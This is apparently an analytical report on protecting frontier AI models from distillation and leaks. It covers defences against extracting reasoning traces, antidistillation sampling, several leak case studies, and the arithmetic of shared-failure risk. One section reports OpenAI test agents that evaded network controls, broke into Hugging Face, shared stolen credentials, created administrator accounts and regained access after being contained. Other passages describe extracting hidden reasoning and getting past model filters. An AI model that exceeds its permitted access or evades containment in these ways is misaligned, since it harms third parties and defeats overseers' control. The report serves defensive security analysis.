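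But these accounts come from anonymous sources, and a delay of a few months doesn't show that distillation was the main cause of several years of progress. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. The company says a new design lets the model match others three to four times its size, which would be an engineering gain if true.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. As a rough calculation, if distillation saved a company two thirds of the computing it needed, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to just over threefold. That would be a large benefit, but the company would still have to make up the rest through its own engineering or more chips.

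A company that relies on distillation also depends on its teacher models. The Shanghai researchers warned in 2024 that too much distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for others to make breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, similarly argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

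### The shape of the loss

Distillation leaks a model's capability gradually. An attacker with half the answers already has a useful data set, and no single answer gives access to the rest of the model. Stealing a random half of the weights, by contrast, may gain the attacker almost nothing.

For a narrow skill, the first answers probably transfer the most capability. They show the student model a method or format it didn't know, while later ones increasingly repeat what it has learned. In Jha's experiment with a cut-down coding model, training on the full model's answers to only 1,863 prompts recovered about half of the ability that the cuts had removed. Broad ability takes many more examples, because examples of code repair teach the student little about chemistry. So a limit on outputs that protects the model as a whole may be far too loose to protect one dangerous skill.

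A developer that checks accounts one at a time could miss the loss. The average account in the February campaigns received about 670 answers, well within any sensible limit *L*, but together the accounts received 16 million. For distillation, it makes more sense to treat all the accounts that supply one buyer as a single compromise. The developer then has to identify those accounts, and the resellers are paid to hide the connection between them.

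The answers are also much smaller than the model. At four bytes per token, 4 billion tokens take up 16 gigabytes, or 1.6% of a one-terabyte model. Sending them out under an egress limit of 100 kB/s would take less than two days.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because it got repeated use out of one expensive query. A company can keep the answers after the developer closes its accounts, filter them again as its methods improve, and use them to train every later model. The answers lose value over time as other models learn the same skills and open-weight models catch up. Early detection is therefore most valuable just after a release, when the new model can do things that no other model available to distill can.

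## Slowing distillation

A developer can slow distillation by restricting who sends queries and how many they send, reducing the amount of useful material in each answer, or looking for signs of copying afterwards.

### Accounts and query budgets

Identity checks and regional blocks help only if the person who passed the check is also the one sending the queries. Resellers help Chinese companies get around regional blocks. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that these Chinese companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

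Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, describe a distiller by three things:

- The query budget *Q* is the total number of calls the distiller can make to the model.
- The data budget *D* is the number of different prompts it has.
- The interface *P* is what the API lets a customer send, how the developer processes the answer, and what comes back.

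*Q* and *D* need separate limits because good prompts are expensive to produce in bulk, while another query costs only its tokens. A distiller with 5,000 good problems and 10,000 queries can ask again wherever the first answer was wrong. The developer has some control over *Q* and full control over *P*, but cannot control what the distiller does with the answers on its own computers.

One way to reduce *Q* is to penalise repeated attempts to extract hidden reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic now sets stricter limits on accounts that keep trying. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, provided that safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand honest requests.

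### Hidden and summarized reasoning

A reasoning trace is especially useful for training because it shows a student model how to break a problem into steps, while the final answer may show only the result. Leading developers therefore hide the trace and return at most a summary. 许 reports that in Anthropic's tests, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summarized traces scored 71.8%.

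Hiding the traces has proved difficult. To avoid storing them, AI developers send each trace to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's software returns it with the next request. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) showed that an ordinary customer could recover traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models through weaker models of the same family. Each company appeared to protect all its traces with a single key, so they formed one compartment. The flaw also exposed customers' credentials. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 traces that customers had published in logs without being able to read them, and found 182 passwords, keys and other credentials.

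OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity in one campaign to extract reasoning traces to early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing their protected reasoning, without breaking the encryption or entering a database.

Anthropic responded partly by limiting which models and organisations can use a trace. Older Claude models can no longer read traces from newer ones, and only the organisation that requested a trace from Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction on editing the earlier conversation around a trace. This restriction applies to new API accounts on four recent models, and to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

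*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a similar change at OpenAI. If a user edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that followed it. Classifiers also check whether the model is leaking its reasoning into tool calls. In OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, a distiller would need about 500 attempts per trace instead of two.

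That would be a very large increase in price, but only for the kinds of attack tested. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in late October the security company Xint disclosed another flaw that exposed raw traces from OpenAI's frontier models. Such a flaw can bring the price back down until the developer fixes it.

These protections also burden honest customers. Some developers who edit a conversation's history for good reasons now have to change their software. O'Shei objects more broadly that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them, because a trace is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. For a business whose agent reads mail from strangers, hiding the trace removes one way to notice that the agent has been hijacked.

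### Antidistillation sampling

A developer can also alter the visible text so that a student learns less from it. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues published in 2025. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Antidistillation sampling changes those probabilities, using a small stand-in for the distiller's student. For each possible next token *y*, it estimates the harm *h*(*y*) that training on the token would do to the student's performance. In simplified form, the new probability is:

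*p*′(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) × exp(*λ* × *h*(*y*))

The symbol ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose the teacher gives one token a 70% chance and another 30%. If the second would do more harm and the formula triples its weight relative to the first, its chance rises to 56%. The developer sets the strength *λ*, and the model answers normally when *λ* is zero.

The teacher's words are then chosen only partly for accuracy, so its own answers get worse. Libon and colleagues report that one setting lowered the teacher's accuracy by 20% and the student's by about 40%. Every customer gets the weaker teacher, including those who never train a student model.

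They then tested a more capable distiller, using 5,231 school maths problems, a teacher with 7 billion weights and a student with 3 billion. The original evaluation had allowed one query per problem and no processing of the answers. Simple clean-up of the collected answers recovered much of the student's lost accuracy without extra queries. With twice as many queries as problems, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings. Letting the distiller write the first word of each answer added about five percentage points more. DeepSeek's API offers that feature, while Anthropic removed it from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and later models.

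It is fair to allow the distiller extra queries, because an honest customer would need them too. If the altered teacher is right 70% of the time and each try is independent, someone who wants a correct answer has to ask 1.4 times on average, or about 7,500 queries for 5,231 problems. A limit low enough to stop a distiller from making those queries would also stop the customer. Libon and colleagues call this larger allowance the matched-utility budget. It grows as the defence gets stronger, and at the stronger settings it restored nearly all of the student's accuracy.

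### What happens after more training

After training a student model to copy a teacher, distillers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations tested the student too soon, before this second stage (*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Copying helps the student at least occasionally solve problems it would otherwise almost never solve, and reinforcement learning can then make those successes reliable.

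To test antidistillation sampling, they used three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. The student was Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion weights, and the teacher had three times as many. They repeated the two lower strengths with a Llama student of 3 billion weights and a larger teacher. These are the students' average scores, in per cent, on three maths tests before and after reinforcement learning (RL):

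| Teacher's answers | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Llama, before RL | Llama, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None used | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Altered, teacher loses 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Altered, teacher loses 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Altered, teacher loses 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | not tested | not tested |

The defence seems to work on Qwen before reinforcement learning, but afterwards the students trained on mildly altered answers do as well as the one trained on unaltered answers. Only the strongest setting does lasting damage to the students, and it removes 86% of the teacher's accuracy, so no customer would pay to use that teacher.

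However, the Qwen averages are weaker evidence than they look, because unaltered distillation left the student only 0.3 points ahead of reinforcement learning alone, and the defence therefore had almost no benefit to remove. The result is clearer on Minerva, one of the harder tests, where the student scored 36.9% without distillation, 39.4% with unaltered answers, and 39.3% and 39.2% at the defence's two lower strengths.

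The Llama results suggest the opposite. Training on unaltered answers raised the student's score by 3.6 points, and both strengths of the defence removed the whole gain. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student may have had a worse teacher. That would still hinder a distiller, but honest customers would get the same worse answers. The experiments show that a defence can fail after further training, but not that it always will.

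### When a defence counts as broken

Because the result depends so much on the distiller, Libon and colleagues want every claim about a defence to state *Q*, *D* and *P*. A defence that holds against one query per problem may fail against two, and both results can be correct. It makes sense to call a defence broken when a distiller within the stated limits can train a student about as good as one trained on unaltered answers. The work of Javaheri and colleagues suggests making the comparison after reinforcement learning, and counting only what distillation adds. One way to express this is:

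benefit kept = (*S*_defended − *S*_none) / (*S*_open − *S*_none)

Here *S*_none is the student's final score without distillation, *S*_open its score after learning from unaltered answers, and *S*_defended its score after learning from altered ones. A value near 1 means the defence is broken, and a value of 0 or less means the distiller gained nothing from the answers. On Minerva, the Qwen student kept 96% of the benefit at the lowest strength and 92% at the middle one. For Llama, the average is below zero at both strengths.

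Summaries did worse than antidistillation sampling by this standard. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model reconstruct approximate traces from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They trained a 3-billion-weight Llama student on the reconstructed traces, then applied reinforcement learning. On hard maths problems, the student did about as well as one trained on full traces from Claude or GPT-5 mini. They had no full Gemini traces for comparison because Google had already fixed the flaw that exposed them. Traces that the weak model wrote without the summaries gave no benefit, so the useful information must have come from the larger models.

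OpenAI got different results. Its students learned coding and defensive security, and those trained on exact traces beat those trained on high-level summaries even after light reinforcement learning, according to O’Shei. The two studies' results could differ because of the subject, the amount of further training, or the reconstruction step. Javaheri and colleagues tested only maths and lacked the resources for reinforcement learning on students above 3 billion weights. In one of their tests, a small gap in favour of full traces also appeared after a second round of training. Summaries probably still slow down a distiller who wants a coding agent, but a developer shouldn't count on them to keep the skill from leaking.

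### Detection across accounts

Batch-level detection means examining queries together, because a single request to prove a theorem looks the same whether it comes from a mathematician or a distiller. Ten thousand related requests from accounts that share a payment method look suspicious. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would produce.

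Distillers try to make their accounts look unrelated. Anthropic reports that Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic identified the company by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of its senior staff.

A distiller can also spread its queries over several companies so that each sees only a small share. The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they observe. This should help against a distiller that switches providers whenever one blocks it, though it would mean sharing information about honest customers whose accounts look unusual.

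Detection is most useful before the distiller has finished. Javaheri and colleagues thought in September that existing batch-level methods probably worked only in hindsight. Anthropic has since become faster, at least in some cases. According to 许, by October it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

Developers can also watermark their model's answers with a faint statistical pattern in the choice of words, which may show up later in a student model trained on them. This could help prove who copied the model, but it wouldn't undo what the student learned. Rephrasing the answers often destroys such patterns.

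### Altering answers only for suspects

A developer can degrade only the answers that go to suspected distillers, rather than every customer's. The US agencies recommend this and want developers to do it without telling the user (Hsiao 2026, *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*). If it works, the distiller pays for the data, trains on it and gets a worse model.

Altering the answers given to suspected distillers may harm honest users who are flagged by mistake. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from a distiller, and a classifier catches all of those but also flags one honest request in a thousand. About half of the altered answers would then go to honest users. The agencies limit the advice to cases where the developer is highly confident, and evidence from a whole group of accounts should reduce the errors. But an honest user who is wrongly flagged may put a subtly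 faulty program to use, whereas they could have complained about a refusal.

Distillers are better prepared for bad answers than most customers are because, according to the agencies, they already check the quality of what they collect to detect countermeasures. An open refusal would be fairer to honest users, but it would alert the distiller.

Some deception is less harmful. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which showed that the company's API silently added descriptions of nonexistent tools to some sessions. These fake descriptions could spoil a recorded session as training data, but would probably harm an honest user less than a wrong answer would.

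### Limiting the total

The number of answers that a distiller collects is roughly:

accounts × answers per account per day × days before the developer closes them

Rate limits reduce how many answers each account can collect per day, and fast detection reduces how long each account lasts, but on a public service the distiller can use more accounts. At the peak rate in Alibaba's campaign, about 860 exchanges per account per day, an account that lasts two hours collects 72 answers. About 11,000 such accounts would supply as many examples as DeepSeek used to train its R1 students. One reseller had more than 20,000 accounts running at once.

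Anthropic's reported 90–99% cut in the data that distillers extract also raises the price of distillation without limiting the total they can extract. If a distiller had to buy ten to a hundred times as many queries for the same data, the four billion tokens priced earlier at $160,000 would cost $1.6 million to $16 million. That might deter a small company, but it is still well below the reported cost of training GPT-4.

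A developer can cap the total output available to a distiller by limiting both the number of accounts and the use of each, as it could in a closed access tier. It can also have the model refuse questions on a dangerous subject, so that opening more accounts doesn't help. Javaheri and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards reportedly stopped a rival from using it to improve the cyber skills of the rival's own model. This protection fails if someone gets past the filters, and it doesn't cover harmless skills that overlap with the dangerous one.

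Both measures mean turning away customers. Anthropic says it has already given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. A competitor that takes neither measure keeps that revenue, and distillers can switch to it.

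## How leaked weights, credentials and code have spread

Distillers have to collect a model's abilities one answer at a time, but a thief or a careless employee can release far more at once. Enough leaks have become public since 2022 to compare how they spread. How much of a leak the owner could undo depended mainly on whether the leaked item still needed the owner's computers to work.

### Three leaks of weights

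NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-written stories, added a model that generates anime-style pictures on 3 October 2022. Three days later, hackers attacked its server and released the model with its training code, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023). Anyone could then download the model and make pictures at home instead of paying NovelAI $10 to $25 a month.

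The leak gave the public only NovelAI's skill at anime, because NovelAI had built its model on Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could already download. Because the gain was limited to anime, researchers could treat the leak as a natural experiment, comparing the market for anime paintings with the markets for other styles.

Anlatan, the company that owns NovelAI, tried to remove the copies through copyright law. In a takedown notice dated 30 November, Anlatan (2022) asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a repository that linked to the leaked model, along with 23 forks (copies of the repository made by other users). The notice came 55 days after the leak, and Anlatan had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before. The repository's name described a version for computers with little video memory, which suggests that people had already adapted the model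 to run on cheaper machines.

Removing a link does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded. On 20 August 2024, NovelAI uploaded its oldest anime model to a public site, and the company now offers those weights for research and personal use. If this is the model that leaked, as seems likely, the leak gave people access about 22 months early.

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later, a download link appeared on the anonymous forum 4chan. The leak did not require hacking Meta. On 10 March, two weeks after the announcement, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that could run the model on an ordinary computer. Almost all tools for running language models at home now rely on llama.cpp.

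In June, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk. They objected that it had released LLaMA despite "the realistic potential for broad distribution" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). According to HeySoCal, the uses they named included writing Tinder profiles and automating the conversations that followed. They also named Alpaca, a chatbot built by Stanford researchers that was taken down in March after giving out misinformation.

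Alpaca is weak evidence of what the leak made possible, because Meta had meant researchers like Stanford's to have the weights. Unlike Stanford, which could close its own chatbot, Meta had no way to switch off the copies of LLaMA on other people's computers.

Meta offered Llama 2 to a much wider public than the first version, and the French company Mistral built its own model from it. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded that model under the name Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Someone posted a link on 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder. In early tests, Miqu mostly matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher.

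VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak within days and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. Mensch described Miqu as an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly" to selected customers. The leaked version was watermarked and quantised, meaning it used fewer bits for each weight.

People used the leaked Mistral model despite its lower precision and watermark. Someone converted the file to a standard format, and that copy was still online in November 2024. In February, the user BarraHome had complained in *Ethical issue(s)* that it was stolen from Mistral, but closed the complaint the same day. In another discussion, also titled *Ethical issue(s)*, a user who wanted the original upload to stay compared chasing the model down to herding cats. The watermark couldn't reverse the leak, though it might have helped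 Mistral trace it to a customer.

Mistral had allowed Miqu to be copied off its computers, and Meta had done the same with LLaMA, so an egress limit would have made no difference in either case. Of the three leaks, only NovelAI's began with an attack on the machines that held the weights.

No leading developer has publicly confirmed a theft or leak of its weights in 2025 or 2026. That is mildly encouraging, but the three earlier leaks became known because somebody posted the files, and a government or rival company would have strong reasons to keep a stolen model secret. Even the hobbyists' unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview went unreported for two weeks.

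### One supplier, up to 700 customers

Salesloft, a marketing software company, sells Drift, which runs AI chatbots on other companies' websites. Customers connect Drift to their own systems, such as the Salesforce databases where they keep client records. For each connection, Drift holds an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program use another without a password.

Attackers got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole OAuth tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 August until at least 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that this affected up to 700 customers.

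Salesforce's compartments worked, in that each customer's account was closed to every other customer. But Salesloft held valid credentials for hundreds of these accounts, so the attackers didn't need a flaw in Salesforce. This is close to threshold loss, because the attackers gained nothing from the accounts until they broke into Salesloft, and then they could open hundreds without attacking any customer separately.

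Limits on each connection contained some of the damage. The tokens also gave access to Google Workspace, but Wiz reports that the attackers reached only a small number of mailboxes, all of which customers had connected to Drift's email feature. A company that had connected only its Salesforce account could still lose its client records, but the attackers did not get its email this way.

On 20 August, Salesloft told customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. The notice didn't mention that the tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google disclosed the theft on 26 August, 18 days after it began. The company then found that the attackers had gone beyond Salesforce, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised (Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens*, 2025).

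Google cancelled the tokens for its own service, and Salesforce and Salesloft cancelled the rest. This cut off the attackers' access, but they kept the data they had copied and were searching it for further credentials. They could use any they found to start another breach, which cancelling Drift's tokens would not prevent.

Expiry dates might have helped more. If the attackers took the tokens before the end of June, the tokens still worked at least five weeks later. Tokens that expired after a week would have been useless by August, unless the attackers could renew them.

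A breach at a supplier doesn't always reach its customers. In 2026, thieves stole internal code repositories from GitHub and offered them for $50,000, later raising the price to $95,000. There was no evidence that they had compromised any customer, though CPO Magazine cautioned that this could change as the investigation continued. The stolen code evidently did not give the thieves working credentials for customers' code, whereas the tokens stolen from Salesloft were so damaging because they gave access to customers' systems.

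### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

A break-in that affected several AI companies in July 2026 began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack computer systems. The usual safeguards were off, and the agents reached the internet despite controls meant to prevent it. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find solutions to the test.

OpenAI's technical report describes how credentials spread among AI agents. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a message board the agents had improvised, where agents in later test runs could use them. Agents then shared credentials from Hugging Face's own systems the same way. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

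Stolen passwords usually spread when thieves sell or publish them, which takes time, but in this case the attackers shared them as they worked. A developer estimating what one agent's credential could release should therefore assume that every other agent in the group will soon have it.

The damage varied a great deal from one system to another:

| System | What the agents reached | What held |
|---|---|---|
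| Hugging Face's servers | 41 workers that process datasets, full control of at least one underlying machine, administrator-level access to one cluster | No evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps |
| Hugging Face's code | Copies of four private repositories, and a proposed change to one | Nobody merged the change, and published software was clean |
| Modal, a cloud computing company | One customer's container (an isolated space for running programs) | Modal's platform and the isolation between customers |
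| A storage company that OpenAI doesn't name | One user's account | No evidence of effects beyond that account |
| OpenAI's research network | Administrator control of a cluster, and tokens for a service that stores secrets | Customer data and public products |

At Hugging Face, the agents went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, on a weekend. At that speed, an alert that waits until Monday is of little use for containment. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

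Narrow permissions stopped some agents. One agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, got temporary credentials for a single machine. It could read information about that machine, but the system refused its requests to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's stored secrets. Other agents read such secrets using different credentials. Applying least privilege to one credential therefore did not protect the cluster, because the agents needed only one other credential with broader permissions.

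Modal separated its customers more successfully. The agents entered through a customer's application that required no login, took full control inside that customer's container, and used it to attack Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its platform and isolation had held, though Fortune (2026) reported more broadly that the agents had accessed Modal's systems. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said its agents had entered four accounts on four outside services during the incident, and that Hugging Face was the only company whose platform itself was compromised.

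Neither company's account lists model weights among the things the agents took. Hugging Face stores many public models, and altering a popular one could have spread the damage to everyone who downloaded it. The public models were not altered, but the agents were looking for test answers and may never have tried to alter them. The unaltered models are therefore weaker evidence of a strong boundary than the requests the system refused.

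#### Containing the agents

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted the tests two days later, and the next day agents reached the internet again. They later used another flaw in the same software to get around OpenAI's network controls.

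On 19 July, agents in a separate test recovered a signing key that earlier agents had left behind after a break-in, and used it to create new administrator credentials. Deleting individual accounts doesn't solve this, because anyone with the key can create more. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and eventually removed the compromised service from that research environment.

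By 23 July, OpenAI also reported that it had shut down every workload using the family of research models involved and restricted access to their weights. Six days later it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family. A developer evidently can't assume it knows where every copy of a model is, even inside its own network.

Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. These steps ended the agents' access but couldn't make the copied code and data secret again. The agents had downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. They had also put a private benchmark archive, in encrypted form, in a public dataset.

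Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, but defenders who have to apply for such access after an attack has started may get it too late.

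The public accounts changed as the investigation went on. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its full report added the four code repositories and credentials for Hugging Face's private network and staff messaging system. Salesloft's first notice also left out the most serious part, so early disclosures are probably a poor basis for estimating how much a breach released.

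Much of the detail also comes from OpenAI, whose agents caused the damage. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach recommends separating what the models did, what the surrounding systems permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed. The evidence on Modal is relatively good by this standard because Modal confirmed OpenAI's account, though Modal also has an interest in saying that its own isolation held.

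### The source code of Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the customer's computer, while the Claude model stays on remote servers. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published a file that let anyone reconstruct the program's source code.

Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, posted a link to the code at 4:23 that morning, US Eastern time. Within hours, people had copied all of its roughly 512,000 lines across GitHub, according to VentureBeat (2026). Anthropic quickly withdrew the package, but developers had already forked the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

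InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic blamed the exposure on human error in packaging the release, "not a security breach". The distinction matters little for containment, since anyone who downloaded the code got what a thief would have. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic had fixed a similar exposure in 2025.

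The leak described in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) did not include Claude's weights, so anyone with the code still needed an account to use the model. The code did not make the model more capable, and Anthropic could still filter or limit requests or close the account.

Outsiders could still learn a lot from the code. Analysts found 44 switches for unreleased features and about 40 tools that needed permission to run, according to CPO Magazine. A competitor could use the same design to build an agent that runs on a different model. The code also revealed that Anthropic added fake tools to some sessions as a defence against distillation, which is much less useful once distillers know what to look for.

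Attackers could also search the code for weaknesses. A security company reported a serious flaw in Claude Code's safety checks within about three days of the leak, according to pete-builds (2026), a small website that tracked events. Criminals also exploited the publicity by offering malware disguised as the leaked code, which could compromise the systems of people looking for a copy.

Takedown requests worked no better than they had for NovelAI. *Anthropic's Tumultuous Week*, on another minor site, reports that Anthropic's request removed more than 8,000 repositories, far more than the company intended. Meanwhile, developers were rewriting the program in other languages to avoid the requests. Anthropic could repair the flaws and change the fake tools in later versions, but competitors would still know how the agent worked.

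### Why some leaks stayed partial

These are the main cases side by side:

| Case | What leaked | How fast it spread | What stayed protected | What the owner could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Weights and training code | Free to download from the day of the attack | Nothing in that model | Some download links |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Public about a week after release to researchers | Nothing in that model | Almost nothing |
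| Miqu, 2024 | Compressed weights | On 4chan the day it appeared | Mistral's newer models | Almost nothing |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Tokens, then customers' data | Up to 700 customers in about ten days | Systems without a connection to Drift | Further access |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Credentials, private code and data | Several clusters in under 13 hours | Public models, and Modal's other customers | Further access |
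| Claude Code, 2026 | Source code | Across GitHub within hours | Claude's weights | Flaws and settings, in later versions |

Some leaks stayed partial because the owners still controlled a server or model that the leaked material depended on. A token works only while a server accepts it, and Claude Code is of limited use without a model, so the owners could limit what happened next. Anyone with the weights of LLaMA needed only a suitable computer. Speed doesn't explain the difference, since Claude Code spread as fast as Miqu and the agents took over Hugging Face's clusters in less than a day.

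A developer can therefore make a leak less damaging by making each item depend on another that is stored elsewhere. This protection can fail, as it did at Salesloft, where customers had separate accounts but one intruder could reach the tokens for all of them.

The cases also show that a leak can be permanent but add much capability only for a limited time. Miqu was useful when it appeared because few open models were as good. The copy still online in November 2024 worked as before, but it added less because better open models had since come out. An owner who can't recall a leaked model can only wait for better open models to appear, and the leaked model could help someone build a weapon in the meantime.

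Six cases are too few to estimate how often a leak spreads. All three sets of weights spread too far to be recalled, but if only half of such leaks did, the chance of seeing three out of three would still be one in eight. The sample also isn't random. Journalists and researchers could study these leaks because the files or the damage became public, so the table would not include a theft that stayed secret or a leak that the owner stopped before anyone copied the files.

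The leaked weights also differ from what leading developers now need to protect. NovelAI's model generated only anime images, Meta had given LLaMA to outside researchers, and Mensch described Miqu as an old model. None was a company's best general model, held in a few guarded locations under an egress limit, so we can't use these cases to estimate how likely such a model is to leak.

The claim that nobody can recall widely copied weights is better supported, because it doesn't depend on counting cases. A single case can also disprove a general assumption, such as that a developer can keep a model private by choosing who receives it. Mistral chose its early customers, but an employee of one of them made the model public.

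## People and systems that can open several compartments

Salesloft was a shared dependency, which is a person, system or supplier whose failure opens several compartments at once. Most deployments contain at least one shared dependency.

### What separate compartments have in common

Administrators are the clearest example. If one administrator maintains the servers for two models, that administrator and anyone who steals their login can get into both, even though the models are separate for everyone else.

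Giving each model its own administrator protects less than it seems to if the administrators all sign in through the same identity system, the software that checks who people are and what they may do. Whoever controls that system can create a new administrator or reset an existing one's password. OpenAI's agents did roughly this in July 2026 with a signing key they found.

A developer that rents machines in two countries under two accounts from the same cloud host still depends on that company's staff to look after both. Operators also tend to run the same serving software on every machine, so an attacker who finds one flaw can use it everywhere. Backup and monitoring tools need access to every compartment. Internal coding assistants are a newer problem of this kind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an assistant that can read the whole codebase may show employees material from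 compartments they have no permission to enter.

Suppliers are easy to overlook because their staff don't appear on the developer's list of accounts. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that one outside partner built all four of the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models reached the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what was probably the forum group's route to Claude Mythos Preview. A few contractors at data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get an API key. Mythos was running there without filters that block dangerous biology questions, so the flaw got the contractors past both the restriction on who could use the model and the restriction on what they could ask. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the route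 the same day.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose each of two compartments has a 1% chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same year with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 years. If 10% of each compartment's failures instead come from a cause that opens both, that probability rises to about 0.0011, eleven times as high.

The calculation uses the beta-factor formula, which comes from the safety analysis of nuclear plants, where engineers needed to know how often a pump and its backup would break down together. Let *q* be the chance that one compartment fails, and *β* the share of its failures that come from the common cause. Then:

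*P*(both fail) ≈ *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²

The first term is the probability that a common cause opens both compartments at once. The second is the probability that they fail independently. With *q* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081, so the 10% of failures that share a cause account for more than 90% of the risk that both compartments open.

For more compartments, the power of 2 becomes 3, 4 and so on, but the first term stays the same. These are the chances that every compartment fails in a year:

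| Compartments | No shared failures | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When a tenth of failures are shared, adding a third compartment cuts the risk by only about 7%, and further compartments barely reduce it. With two compartments, reducing the shared portion from 10% to 1% cuts the risk more than fivefold. A developer with money for one more measure should therefore probably spend it on separating the administrators or the sign-in systems before adding another compartment.

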